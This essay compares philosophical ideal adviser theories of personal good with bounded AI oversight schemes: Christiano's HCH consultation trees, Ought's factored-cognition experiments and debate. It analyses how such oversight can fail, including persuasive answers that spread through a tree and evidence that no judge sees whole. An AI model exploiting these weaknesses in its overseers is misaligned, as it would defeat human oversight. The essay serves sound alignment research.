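# Do bounded overseers avoid the objections to fully informed ideal advisers?

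## Fully informed advisers and bounded overseers

Ideal adviser theories are accounts of what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally right. They hold that an option is good for someone if a version of that person who had full information and reasoned without error would want the actual person to choose it. Full information means every relevant fact about the options, including what living each one would be like. Rosati (1995), a critic of these theories, gave the name to views that Henry Sidgwick suggested and that John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later advanced.

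Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, also need a standard of good judgment. Some of their proposals rely on a bounded overseer instead of an all-knowing adviser. A bounded overseer is a procedure for judging an AI system's answers or actions in which no participant on the judging side ever has all the relevant information. Few philosophers or AI researchers have directly asked whether such procedures avoid the objections to ideal advisers.

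### From actual desires to informed ones

The simplest desire-based theory of a person's good holds that something is good for her if and only if she desires it. Cases of ignorance are enough to refute it. In a well-known example from Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams was writing about reasons for action, not well-being, and he concluded that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, even though drinking it would be rational given his false belief. Drinking it would not be good for him either. Ignorance can also keep someone from desiring what would be good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love pineapple but has no desire for it because she has never tasted it.

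The natural repair is to ask what people would want if they knew more. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick observed that people want things they know to be bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, and that they are often disappointed when they get what they wanted. Actual desire therefore picks out only "apparent good". To correct this, he first supposed that the person has a perfect forecast of the result, "emotional as well as intellectual". But a result can match the forecast and still have bad consequences, so the forecast has to cover those too.

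Sidgwick noticed that some conduct changes what people want. A man might sink into "the life of a contented pig" and never regret it, so the absence of later regret cannot show that he chose well. Sidgwick's final version therefore ties the test to the moment of choice. A man's future good is what he would *now* desire and seek if, at the moment of choosing, he could correctly foresee where each possible course would lead and imagine the results fully enough. Sidgwick thought this too elaborate to be what people ordinarily mean by their good, and he leaned towards a view on which the desire for one's good carries a dictate of reason. But he granted that the definition was intelligible, and that it explained an ideal in terms of actual or hypothetical facts, without a separate judgment of value.

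Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, applied the idea to whole plans of life. He held that a person's real good depends on the objectively rational plan, which is the one she would adopt after careful reflection on all the relevant facts and on what it would be like to carry out each plan. Someone who does her best with the information she has follows a subjectively rational plan, which may turn out badly through no fault of hers. Rawls meant full information as a criterion of a good plan, not as a method for finding one. He did not expect anyone to deliberate until she found the best plan, because past some point further deliberation is not worth the effort.

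Brandt put more weight on the process. In his 1979 account, which Murphy (1999) quotes, a desire is rational if it would survive or result from "cognitive psychotherapy", which means confronting desires with relevant information. Loeb (1995) describes this as the greatest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic. Brandt meant it to settle practical questions. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new post after such therapy.

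Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how the requirements on a fully informed self grow. Facts about one option seem insufficient, since a well-grounded desire also depends on the alternatives. The informed self also needs greater powers of understanding to make use of the facts. Even a choice between two films depends on how each would affect the viewer, and on this way of thinking only someone who has experienced both can know that. The informed self ends up with complete information about every life open to the person, the capacity to understand it, experience of all those lives, and instrumental rationality, which is competence in fitting means to ends. Most of the later problems stem from this idealization, which no actual person comes close to meeting.

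### Copying the informed self or taking its advice

One difficulty arises as soon as the informed self knows more than the actual one. In a LessWrong post comparing ideal adviser theories with a proposal for AI, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to go to a film and would benefit from looking up the times. Her fully informed self doesn't want to look them up, because she already knows them. If a person's good were whatever her informed self would want for itself, it would not include looking up the times or learning anything else the informed self already knows.

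Philosophers distinguish an example model from an advice model. On the example model, a person should do what her informed self would do. On the advice model, she should do what her informed self would want her to do, given her ignorance and other limitations. On this model, the filmgoer's informed self would advise her to check the times.

The advice model also handles failings other than ignorance. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses Michael Smith's version of Gary Watson's case of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. A fully rational player would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. The actual player is so angry that she would hit her opponent in the face with her racquet if she went over, so a rational adviser would tell her to leave the court and calm down. Johnson (1997), however, argues in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically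 Rational* that the example model can accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that the advice model loses the connection between reasons and motivation that it was supposed to explain. Tubert disagrees, arguing that a good adviser already treats the person's basic desires and capacities as part of her circumstances. This dispute concerns reasons for action, but a theory of personal good faces a similar choice.

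Railton adopted the advice model in "Facts and Values" (1986). He held that an individual's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his actual position with complete and vivid knowledge of it and of himself, and made no mistakes in reasoning or in fitting means to ends. The phrase "want himself to want" makes this an advice model, because the person's good depends on what his informed self would want for him in his original situation, rather than on what the informed self would want for his own life.

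Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, constructs an ideal adviser, A+, by giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his body, mind, history and surroundings. A+ then considers what he would want to want if he found himself in A's condition. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. In a footnote, Railton admits that the information that turns A into A+ may disturb the desires it was meant to reveal, and that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he considers A.

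Defenders of informed desire disagree about what the adviser contributes. Railton held that facts about Lonnie and his surroundings make the fluids good for him, and that these facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would favor them. Others hold that the desires themselves make an option good. Sobel, for instance, describes subjectivists as holding that the right sort of desire grounds a person's good and does not merely track it. A verdict has a constitutive role if it grounds the good in this way, so that the option is good because the adviser favors it. It has an evidential role if it is only a fallible guide to what is good.

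David Enoch uses this contrast to ask why anyone should idealize desires at all. As Sobel reports the argument, people have reason to clean a watch or replace its battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a dirty watch would be as good as a clean one. Sobel replies that information has a simpler justification. It gives the person an accurate idea of what she is choosing, much as a careful taste test helps someone find out which ice cream she likes best. This answer seems good for ice cream but less clearly adequate when the choice would change the person choosing. Philosophers also still dispute the theory's foundations. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) argues that it is hard to see why an idealized self's love of music should give any reason to an actual person who is unmoved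 by music.

### Three objections

Three objections matter most for the comparison with AI oversight. Rosati argues that full information would turn the adviser into a different agent, whose wishes need not carry any authority for the actual person. She also argues, as does Sobel in a 1994 article, that no one could take in and compare very different lives from a single standpoint, because fully appreciating one can rule out fully appreciating another. Shemmer's discussion supports a third objection, that the advice may be unusable because it could rest on grounds the actual person has no reason to accept.

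All of these philosophers had one very knowledgeable person in mind. Applying their objections to groups of people with limited knowledge, or to judges of AI systems, extends their arguments and needs its own defense.

### Why AI researchers need a standard

An AI system that learns from human approval also learns from mistakes that people approved without noticing. That may not matter much for simple tasks, where a person can check the result, but it matters a great deal when the system writes a program too large for anyone to read or recommends a course of action whose effects nobody can trace. "Do what the user would approve of" is a poor instruction in such cases, and "do what is good" is too vague to train a system on.

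The first comment under the LessWrong post illustrates the point with chess. Telling a programmer to write a program that makes good moves doesn't help her if a good move is defined as a wise and well-informed one. She needs a definition that a computer could apply in principle, such as a move that leads to a winning position under the rules. She can then work on approximating it, even though no available computer could search every line of play. The commenter wants a description of beneficial behavior that a computer could also apply in principle. An AI system with an accurate model of a man's decisions could predict that he will drink a glass of bleach he mistakes for water. To help him, it has to combine what he values with what is in the glass, and hand him water.

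That is close to the philosophers' informed desire, and the post examines a proposal that is even closer. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004, would have an AI system work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, among other improvements. According to the post, the proposal's role is to provide evidence of what is good for a person. An ideal adviser theory defines a person's good, so it has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case. A method for AI only has to find that good with reasonable accuracy, so some objections that would be fatal to the definition may be tolerable in the method.

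Bounded overseers belong to this practical tradition, but they do not require anyone to predict the wishes of a fully informed person. One comes from Paul Christiano's research program, which *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes as aiming to let people build arbitrarily powerful AI assistants that only try to help their operators. Such an assistant would often know more than the operator about the question at hand, so somebody has to decide what counts as help.

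Christiano's consultation tree, or HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), is an idealized process for answering a question. A person answers with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. The copy who receives the original question, called the root, gives the final answer, and no copy sees all of the work.

In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a human judge decides between them after hearing only the part of the argument that the debaters choose to contest. The judge relies on each debater to expose the other's errors and never inspects everything that bears on the question.

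### Mara's choice

In an invented case, Mara has a settled job that she likes and does well. A religious community has invited her to join, which would mean giving up the job and living by the community's rule. She expects that joining would change what she cares about. She now values her independence and professional reputation, but after some years in the community she would probably value prayer and shared life far more, and her old ambitions might seem rather small to her. If she stays in the job, her present concerns will probably deepen, and the community's way of life may come to seem narrow.

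Some of Mara's uncertainty is like Lonnie's. She may not know whether the community is solvent, how former members have fared, or whether her employer would take her back. An adviser who knew these things could help her without raising any philosophical puzzle. The rest of her problem is harder, because whichever choice she makes would tend to turn her into someone who approves of it.

Rawls thought that people can choose now which desires they will have later, and that they make this choice in light of their existing desires. On that view, Mara should judge both futures by what matters to her today, with a vivid understanding of each. Sidgwick's example of the contented pig explains part of the view's appeal, since being happy after joining, or after staying in the job, would not prove that she had chosen well. Yet her present concerns are among the things she is deciding whether to keep,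 and a vivid enough understanding of religious life might change them. Shemmer describes a very similar case, in which the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. The informed self then wants his actual self to follow him, which looks unreasonable from the actual self's point of view.

Now suppose Mara puts her question to a bounded overseer. In a consultation tree, one copy of her might study the accounts of people who joined while another looks into her career prospects, and neither would have lived through either future. In a debate, she might act as judge and hear only a dispute about whether members usually stay close to their families. Neither procedure requires a version of Mara with the ideal adviser's enormous experience.

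There is some reason to expect bounding the overseer to help. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, pointed out that her arguments count only against theories that require a person to know everything about her options. Even Rosati might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. But such a theory uses less information, whereas a tree or a debate is supposed to let people with little information reach verdicts that draw on a great deal of it.

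The LessWrong post considers a parliament of simulated versions of one person, developed along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. According to the post, this arrangement avoids several of Sobel's objections to a single adviser who remembers many lives, but no member could compare her own life with all the others, and the result might depend on who gets a seat. Trees and debates differ from parliaments, but they also need someone to divide up the question and some way to turn partial views into a verdict. In Mara's case, no copy compares all the lives, so the procedure must supply that comparison another way. It is therefore unclear whether limiting what each participant knows removes the objections or moves them to another part of the procedure.

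## Consultation trees: many short-lived copies of one person

The answer to a complicated question usually depends on the answers to many simpler ones. In one of Christiano's examples, the length of a flight depends on the weather and the competence of the crew, and the crew's competence depends on each of its members. A person would find the original question much easier if she could first learn the right answer to every related one. Christiano's proposal gives her this help without assuming that anybody already has the answers. She gets them from copies of herself, who work on the related questions in the same way.

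### Considered judgment

Christiano called the earliest version "considered judgment". In this thought experiment, a person receives a question, Q, and spends a few days trying to answer it. She can write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend. She can also put any question to an oracle, J, an imaginary device that replies instantly. The same person starts the same few days over for each possible question, with the same oracle. Her answers make up a new oracle, which Christiano writes as R[J].

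R[J] should be at least as good as J, since she can always pass on J's answer, and it may be better, because she can combine several of J's answers or notice mistakes in them. If the two differ, further reflection would still change her mind. J therefore reflects her considered judgment only when J = R[J], meaning that a few days' thought with J's help leads her to the answer J already gives. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium, Rawls's term for moral principles and particular judgments that fit together after mutual adjustment.

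Chess shows how this could take someone well beyond her own ability. Suppose she has to decide whether White can force a win from some position. She lists White's legal moves and asks J, for each one, whether White wins from the resulting position. If any answer is yes, she answers yes. She can recognize checkmate without help, and if J is right about the positions one move away, she will be right about this one. The same reasoning applies at each step back from the final positions, so her considered judgment could be perfect even if she is a weak player. She would see only the next moves and J's reports on what follows from them, never the whole winning strategy.

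Considered judgment does not supply missing evidence, however. Christiano's example is the exact weight of Mars, which someone without the relevant measurements cannot work out by reflection. He doubted that this was a drawback, because a machine that asked for her considered judgment about what to do could get the answer that it should run an experiment. But it makes considered judgment very different from an ideal adviser. If the religious community Mara is thinking of joining has hidden its debts, her ideal adviser knows about them, whereas her considered judgment can at best be that she should ask for audited accounts.

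### Humans consulting HCH

The recursive version got its name from *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post that Christiano first published in January 2016. In it, Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Asking the machine therefore amounts to consulting the tree of copies. The machine corresponds to J, and the requirement that it match Hugh's own answers is again the equation J = R[J]. Christiano calls HCH the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he adds that the idea has plenty of problems.

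*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide reasoning among many people, uses the example question "What is 351 × 5019?" The copy at the root of the tree might ask three other copies for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. They reply with 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and the root adds these up to get 1,761,669. The copy who multiplied by 50 does not need to know about the larger multiplication. Each copy has 15 minutes, so a harder multiplication would need more copies.

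In the basic version, now usually called weak HCH, a copy receives a question, may consult other copies, returns an answer and is finished. Everything one copy learns from another has to fit into a question or an answer, which is a problem with large amounts of data. For example, nobody could sort a list of a million names if the list had to fit into the question. Ought suggests pointers, which are labels that stand for data. A copy can pass a pointer to another copy without reading the data, or open it and read a small part.

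Strong HCH, which Christiano later called simply HCH, allows more communication between copies. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, they can communicate with one another directly, and can read and write to a shared memory. They can also send follow-up questions to a copy they consulted earlier. This makes the tree more capable, but the copies may not stay short-lived. A copy who remembered a thousand follow-up conversations would no longer resemble someone who had thought for a day. Ought's proposed implementation avoids this by saving the written workspace instead of the worker's state of mind. A different worker can then pick up the notes and reply, but without whatever the first worker had understood and not written down.

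HCH has had at least three uses, which call for different tests. As a philosophical abstraction, it tries to make the vague idea of enlightened judgment precise, so it should fit people's intuitions about that idea. For example, an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives and change only when new information arrives. Presumably it should also answer the question asked. But an altruistic copy might instead return other information, such as a treatment for cancer, if it decided that this would do more good.

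As an alignment scheme, HCH is a target for AI systems to approximate, so the concerns are whether anyone can build a good approximation and whether it would be as useful as other AI systems. HCH is more definite than coherent extrapolated volition, which gives little idea of how to compute what people would want.

The third use treats HCH as a model of computation. If every copy reliably follows a simple procedure, one copy can work out step 500 of a calculation by asking others for the relevant parts of step 499. With no limit on its size, a weak tree can solve any problem that an ordinary computer could solve in exponential time, meaning that the time may multiply with each addition to the length of the problem. A strong tree with pointers can solve anything a computer could solve in any finite time. These results are mainly about the arrangement, since they require only that Hugh follow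 the procedure reliably. The comparison with ideal advisers depends mainly on the first reading, where Hugh's identity and judgment matter a great deal.

### Why a solution exists, and why there may be several

It isn't obvious that any oracle can satisfy J = R[J]. Suppose that when Hugh is given a certain yes-or-no question, he asks the oracle the same question and then gives the opposite answer. Then no fixed answer from the oracle can match his.

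Christiano solves this by letting the oracle answer at random. If it says yes with probability p, contrary Hugh says yes with probability 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is one half. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to every question at once. The theorem applies to a closed, bounded region without dents or holes, in a space with finitely many dimensions. Any continuous rule that sends each point of such a region to a point in the same region must leave at least one point where it is. Here, a point is a list of the probabilities with which an oracle gives each possible answer to each possible question. Christiano limits questions and answers to computer files of at most a gigabyte, so the list is finite, though extremely long. The rule takes J to R[J]. The rule is continuous because Hugh can consult the oracle only a limited number of times in a few days, so a slight change in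 its probabilities changes his only slightly.

The same difficulty arises in game theory, where each player may try to predict players who are predicting her. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano 2015) introduced an oracle that can answer questions about machines with access to the same oracle. Ordinary computer programs cannot all predict one another this way, for much the same reason that no fixed answer satisfies contrary Hugh.

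Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is unique or good. When Hugh contradicts the oracle, the solution is a coin toss, which is no better than guessing. If he instead repeats whatever the oracle tells him, the definition of HCH doesn't determine his answer, because the equation is satisfied by an oracle that always says yes, one that always says no, and every mixture of the two.

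Christiano also described a more worrying case, in which some answer V makes anyone who reads it reply with V, whatever the question. An oracle that always returned V would then satisfy the equation, as long as Hugh always consulted it before replying. A commenter on Christiano's post described the same possibility as a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader. Christiano thought this extreme outcome unlikely, since Hugh can answer some questions without help and no one knows whether any answer has this power. But he accepted that the equation could have a bad solution, and that ruling this out would take work.

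V need not overpower everyone who reads it. Suppose that every copy asks ten questions, and that each time a copy reads V there is a one-in-five chance that he passes it on. Let v be the proportion of answers that are V. A fixed point then has to satisfy

v = 1 − (1 − 0.2v)¹⁰.

One solution is v = 0, where V never appears. Another is v ≈ 0.84, where V has displaced most other answers. The second solution exists because ten chances of one in five give two expected transmissions. An epidemic can likewise sustain itself when each patient infects more than one other person. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a moderately persuasive bad argument could be as serious a problem as a perfect mental virus.

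### Making the questions come to an end

The problem with deferential Hugh is that his question goes round in a circle, or down an infinite tower of copies, and no one works on it. Queries are well-founded if this cannot happen, that is, if every chain of questions ends with one that a copy answers directly. The solution is then unique. The last copies in each chain consult no one, so their answers (or the probabilities of their answers, if they sometimes act at random) depend only on what Hugh is like. The answers of the copies just above them depend only on Hugh and those earlier answers. The same reasoning applies at every level up to the root, so there cannot be a second solution.

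Commenters on paulfchristiano's post discussed how Hugh could arrange this. He could answer directly when he can, and otherwise ask only questions that are smaller than his own in some well-defined sense. To avoid circles, he could attach to each question a list of the questions that led to it, so that a copy who finds his own question on the list knows to stop. He could also report that he made no progress. Evaluating chess positions requires a similar precaution because positions can recur. If the answer for one position depends on a second, and the second depends on the first, a careless procedure could count a draw as a win.

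Ought describes a method that stops the process even if Hugh doesn't notice circles. The root starts with a budget for the total number of calls and gives part of it to each copy it consults. A copy with no budget left has to answer alone. Since the budget can only shrink, the process must stop. A chain can end because the question has become easy or because the budget has run out. Both endings give a unique result, but the second may produce a guess.

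Well-founded queries also give some protection against V. Copies at the bottom of the tree read no one else's answers, so they cannot pick it up, and V never appears unless some copy invents it. But if one copy in a million does so unprompted, and the other numbers stay as before, the chance that the root returns V is about one in a thousand in a tree of ten levels and about one in two in a tree of twenty. For example, a copy far down might ignore his question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is alarming enough, copies higher up may think it responsible to pass it on, so V can spread even if every copy is trying to help.

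### A billion copies and ten answers

A commenter asked Christiano what the hardest problem is that a ten-level tree could solve if each copy had one day and could make ten queries. Such a tree has one copy on the first level, ten on the second, a hundred on the third, and a billion on the tenth. Its 1,111,111,111 copies each do one day's work, for a total of about 3 million person-years. Nine-tenths of them are on the bottom level and cannot consult anyone.

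The root reads only ten answers. Each rests on 111,111,111 days of work, or some 300,000 years, but must be short enough for the root to absorb in part of a day. If she spent half of an eight-hour working day reading, she would have 24 minutes for each. The copies' discoveries can affect her verdict only through these short answers, and a similar limit applies at every level above the bottom.

How long this would take depends on whether the questions depend on one another's answers. If every copy could send ten queries at once, the longest chain of work would last ten days. If each had to read one answer before framing the next question, only one copy could work at a time, and the tree would need the full 3 million years. The ideal version avoids this delay by assuming that answers arrive instantly. As another commenter on paulfchristiano's post put it, each person's time has to freeze while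 the others work.

Suppose the person is Mara, and the root has asked whether she should join the community. Every copy begins with what Mara already knows and cares about. A copy on the sixth level adds a narrow question, such as whether the community's buildings need repair, along with what she finds out in her day and the answers to her ten queries. She may have no idea that the question has anything to do with a religious vocation. The root knows the original question and the ten answers, and little or nothing about the evidence behind them. (Whether these copies are all still Mara is a matter for the objection that the adviser is a different agent.)

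The tree as a whole can be said to know everything its copies have found out only in the sense that each finding is somewhere in the tree and could have influenced the result. No one has understood all the findings together, and many may have had no influence. For example, one copy might learn that new members hand over their savings, and report that the practice is common and legal. Another might learn that the community is short of money, and report that it has survived worse. Neither answer sounds alarming, and perhaps no copy sees both pieces of evidence. Anyone who did would realize that Mara could lose her savings and then her home.

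Ought recognized this kind of failure, in which the result is wrong even though no one makes a mistake given what she can see. It suggested a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data, which further copies can inspect for gaps. But those copies would also have to inspect the tree in pieces, so if they are bad at combining partial views, they might be unable to discover it.

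Christiano was fairly optimistic, guessing that ten levels, ten queries and one day per copy was "in the ballpark" of what it would take to learn general relativity starting with no calculus, depending on the person and provided that the copies could use pointers. He said that it was hard to know and that most people were less hopeful. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what people at the various levels would spend their days doing. Skills that take years to form raise a further problem that belongs with the objection about comparing different lives.

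*Paul's research agenda FAQ* acknowledges that accumulated knowledge is a difficulty for weak trees, and gives the example of someone who knows no calculus and has to design a rocket. In a strong tree, the knowledge could build up in the shared memory while the copies worked on it like ants in a colony, though the FAQ admits some confusion about the details. If the scheme worked, the design might be sound even though no copy could explain the rocket.

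The tree is quite different from a single person with 3 million years to think, although the FAQ presents HCH as an attempt to capture something like what that person could do. A person who thought for that long would remember earlier attempts, acquire new interests and probably change beyond recognition, whereas each copy starts afresh. Starting afresh may be an advantage if the aim is to preserve Mara's present outlook, but it is a disadvantage wherever progress depends on long familiarity with a subject.

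A large tree also resembles a bureaucracy, and large organizations often do worse than their members could. The usual reply is that people in organizations have different interests, so they protect their departments and claim credit, while copies of one person would have no reason to. This reply is good but incomplete. Economists do attribute many of the costs of organizing work to conflicts of interest, but people who share a goal still have trouble telling one another what they need. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of a group that wants more revenue for YouTube and asks a second group to increase the number of views. The second group doesn't know what the views are for, so it raises the number by counting each view three times.

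Copies of Mara would have an advantage over strangers in this respect, because they know what she tends to care about. A copy who looks into the community's legal status can guess why Mara might want to know, whereas a lawyer meeting her for the first time could not. The advantage shrinks as the questions get narrower, and a copy asked only to check the rules on charitable property has little basis for guessing why she is asking.

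Repetition can correct some mistakes. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But three copies of one person, asked the same question in the same words, will tend to make the same mistake, so the tree would need to vary the wording or the method. Repetition also uses up queries, and each copy has only ten. If every copy asked each question three times, it could ask only three different questions, and the ten-level tree would cover 29,524 distinct questions instead of over a billion.

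### Replacing the copies with trained systems

Nobody can run a billion copies of a person, so paulfchristiano defines three practical versions that replace the copies. In the first, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. In the second, a reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to find the answer that a human would rate most highly after consulting the system. In the third, traders in a market predict what a human will say after consulting the market.

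The practical version only has to predict one person's next reply, given the help she actually receives, not what the ideal tree would say. An algorithm that could predict the ideal tree might give better answers, but it would be much harder to build, since no one has the tree's answers to train it on. Christiano proposed that the algorithm should answer alone 99% of the time, and that in the remaining 1% a person should work out the answer with its help, to provide fresh training data.

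Even then, the algorithm has to train on the right questions. Almost all questions drawn at random from all possible files would be gibberish, so an algorithm trained on them could get 99.999% right and still fail on every question that anyone cared about. Christiano's solution was to have the algorithm also predict which questions people would ask in the course of their work, and to train it on those.

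None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it is built on. Christiano's intuition was that the reinforcement learning version could probably match the capability of its learner, but that the other two probably could not match what they are built on. He was also unsure whether the results would still reflect the person's judgment. If the person refuses to act on advice she cannot check, the system becomes safer but less capable.

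In Christiano's wider research program, the trained systems are further still from the ideal tree. Several instances of an AI assistant work together on a problem, and developers train a single new assistant with the group's help, then repeat the process with the new assistant. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, no system produced this way thinks like a tree of copies, although the group stage looks somewhat like one. The FAQ expects the new assistant to think in ways that HCH would approve of, though its author admits to not fully understanding what that means. An argument that nobody in the ideal tree ever holds too much information therefore applies to the people and copies who judge a trained assistant's work, but not to the assistant itself, which may have absorbed an enormous amount.

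### Experiments with people

Ought tested the underlying idea with human participants. Ought (2018) described the aim as dividing difficult questions into small, mostly context-free pieces that people who "don't know the big picture" could supervise. It called this factored cognition. Ought built an application called Mosaic for recursive question-answering and a simpler one called Relay.

In the Relay experiment, from September to November 2018, programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems. Each worked for ten minutes, then left the code and a page of notes for the next person. A single programmer would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. The 103 volunteers put in 48 hours of work, started 40 problems and solved four. One problem went through 41 people without a solution, apparently because of a mistake in a single line of code that no one found in ten minutes.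 Some players spent their whole turn reading what earlier players had written. Players made more progress when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

This is weak evidence against consultation trees. The players were inexperienced, many problems received only a few turns, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. The players also worked one after another and could see the original problem, whereas a copy in a tree sees only her own part. Still, the experiment shows how quickly catching up can use up a short-lived copy's time.

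Ought (2020) gave people an easier task, checking an argument that someone else had already divided into steps. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Participants who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed.

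The analysis covered 2,722 individual judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-layer arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. It classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 65% for one-layer arguments, but Ought did not regard this difference as established.

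These are also the most favorable figures. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on the rule for combining their estimates, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. Under two other rules, accuracy fell to 59% and 55%. The experts worked for Ought, and the same expert usually produced both the claim and the argument for it, with instructions to choose claims that suited a two-layer argument. So the experiment shows that people with very little context can catch some bad arguments, but it provides little evidence of how reliably they could do so for claims in general.

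Longer arguments might do better, as Ought hoped, because each step could be simpler, but the steps would have to be much simpler. If the steps in a true argument pass independently and at the same rate, accepting ten of 24 true claims over about four steps implies that each step passes roughly 80% of the time. An argument with twenty such steps would pass less than 2% of the time.

The mistakes are perhaps more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations from the review called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support it. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to convey. Under one of the less favorable rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the participants had not noticed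 that key evidence was missing.

Some true claims failed for a related reason. One reviewer conveyed a good opinion of a film by describing a series of small humiliations that the heroine suffers, without saying that the film was good. The paragraph as a whole was clearly favorable, but little of that came through in any single sentence. Former members' accounts of life in Mara's community could well be similar. A copy who read a whole memoir might get a strong sense of what the life was like but be unable to put it into an answer that another copy could use.

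Ought's participants also had help that a consultation tree would lack. An expert who had read the whole review decided how to divide up each argument and which passages mattered. The root who divides up Mara's question has read none of the memoirs or accounts, so she has to decide what to ask about them before she knows what they contain.

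## Debate judges: deciding from one line of an argument

In debate, two AI systems that may have studied all the evidence break the question into parts. Each looks for the weakest point in the other's argument, and a person rules on that point.

### The protocol

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, having been told, for example, to choose whichever system "said the most useful true thing". Whatever one system gains, the other loses. The systems improve by playing against copies of themselves, as AI systems did with Go. After training, they can answer questions without holding a debate.

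In the paper's example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has no reply that it expects will change the judge's mind. The judge may have felt sure after each earlier statement, so her confidence is no reason to stop.

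Each system has to stick to one line of argument rather than list everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches or average temperatures. If Alice proposes Alaska and then responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she has admitted that Alaska wasn't the best answer, and she loses. Refuting a single claim is enough to win, whereas competitive debaters lose credit if they leave any of their opponents' arguments unanswered. Neither system has to defend an answer it considers false, and both may give the same one.

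All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system's best way to win should be to tell the truth. They regard it as an empirical claim, which might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### One path out of a billion statements

Suppose that a debate opens with one statement and that there are ten possible replies at each of nine further steps. The tree of possible debates then contains

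1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

statements, as many as there are copies in the ten-level consultation tree. The judge reads one path through it, which is ten statements long.

An example adapted from the paper shows how such a short path could be enough. Alice claims that there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below one billion. She supports this by dividing the range into ten blocks of 100 million and giving a count for each. The judge checks that the ten counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that block into ten, and so on. After nine divisions the block contains a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Bob chose well, the judge's nine additions and one simple test have exposed an error in a count that she could never have carried out herself.

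The judge can find Alice's mistake mainly because Bob chooses which blocks to examine. If Alice had only one number wrong and the judge picked blocks at random, the judge would have a one in a billion chance of reaching that number. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about Go. An amateur can't evaluate professional moves, but she can count the final score, and the winner of a game is probably the better player. The path a debate takes is evidence about the whole tree only because strong opponents chose it.

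"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a particular wrong digit at the start. The figure was only 74.4% if the liar could wait and use whichever wrong digit worked, so short debates are informative partly because the debaters have committed themselves to an answer.

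### What the complexity result proves

Roughly speaking, computer scientists call a method practical if it runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A polynomial-time judge working alone can decide only fairly easy problems. If an AI system offers her a solution, she can also decide problems whose solutions are easy to check. A second system that attacks the solution lets her decide harder problems, and further rounds of attack and reply are thought to let her decide still harder ones.

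Irving and colleagues proved that such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters argue optimally and the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The proof treats a debate about a question q as a formula:

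∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

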